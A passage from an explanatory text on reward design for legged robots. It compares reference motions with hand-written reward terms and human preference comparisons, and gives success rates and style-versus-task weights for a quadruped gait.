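Examples have a smaller advantage for steady walking than they did in 2022, because Seo and colleagues have since trained humanoids with fewer than ten written terms. They help more with movements such as the roll off the platform, which are hard to describe in a formula. One recording can also be used for several tasks. Yang and colleagues varied the size and position of the objects in their recordings and computed a new reference for each variation. A policy trained on the enlarged set succeeded in 79 per cent of simulated trials across all the variations, close to the 82 per cent for the original motions.

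Designers who use example motions still have to choose how much weight to give style and the task. The reward for the A1 with the dog's gait had a weight of 0.65 on style and 0.35 on the task, and the robot was slower than commanded at all four speeds. A larger task weight might have corrected this but made the gait somewhat worse. With comparisons, human judges make the trade-off themselves each time they choose between a faster clip and a smoother one. They don't have to state a number, but two judges may weigh speed and smoothness differently, and the reward model has to fit a single reward to both judges' choices.
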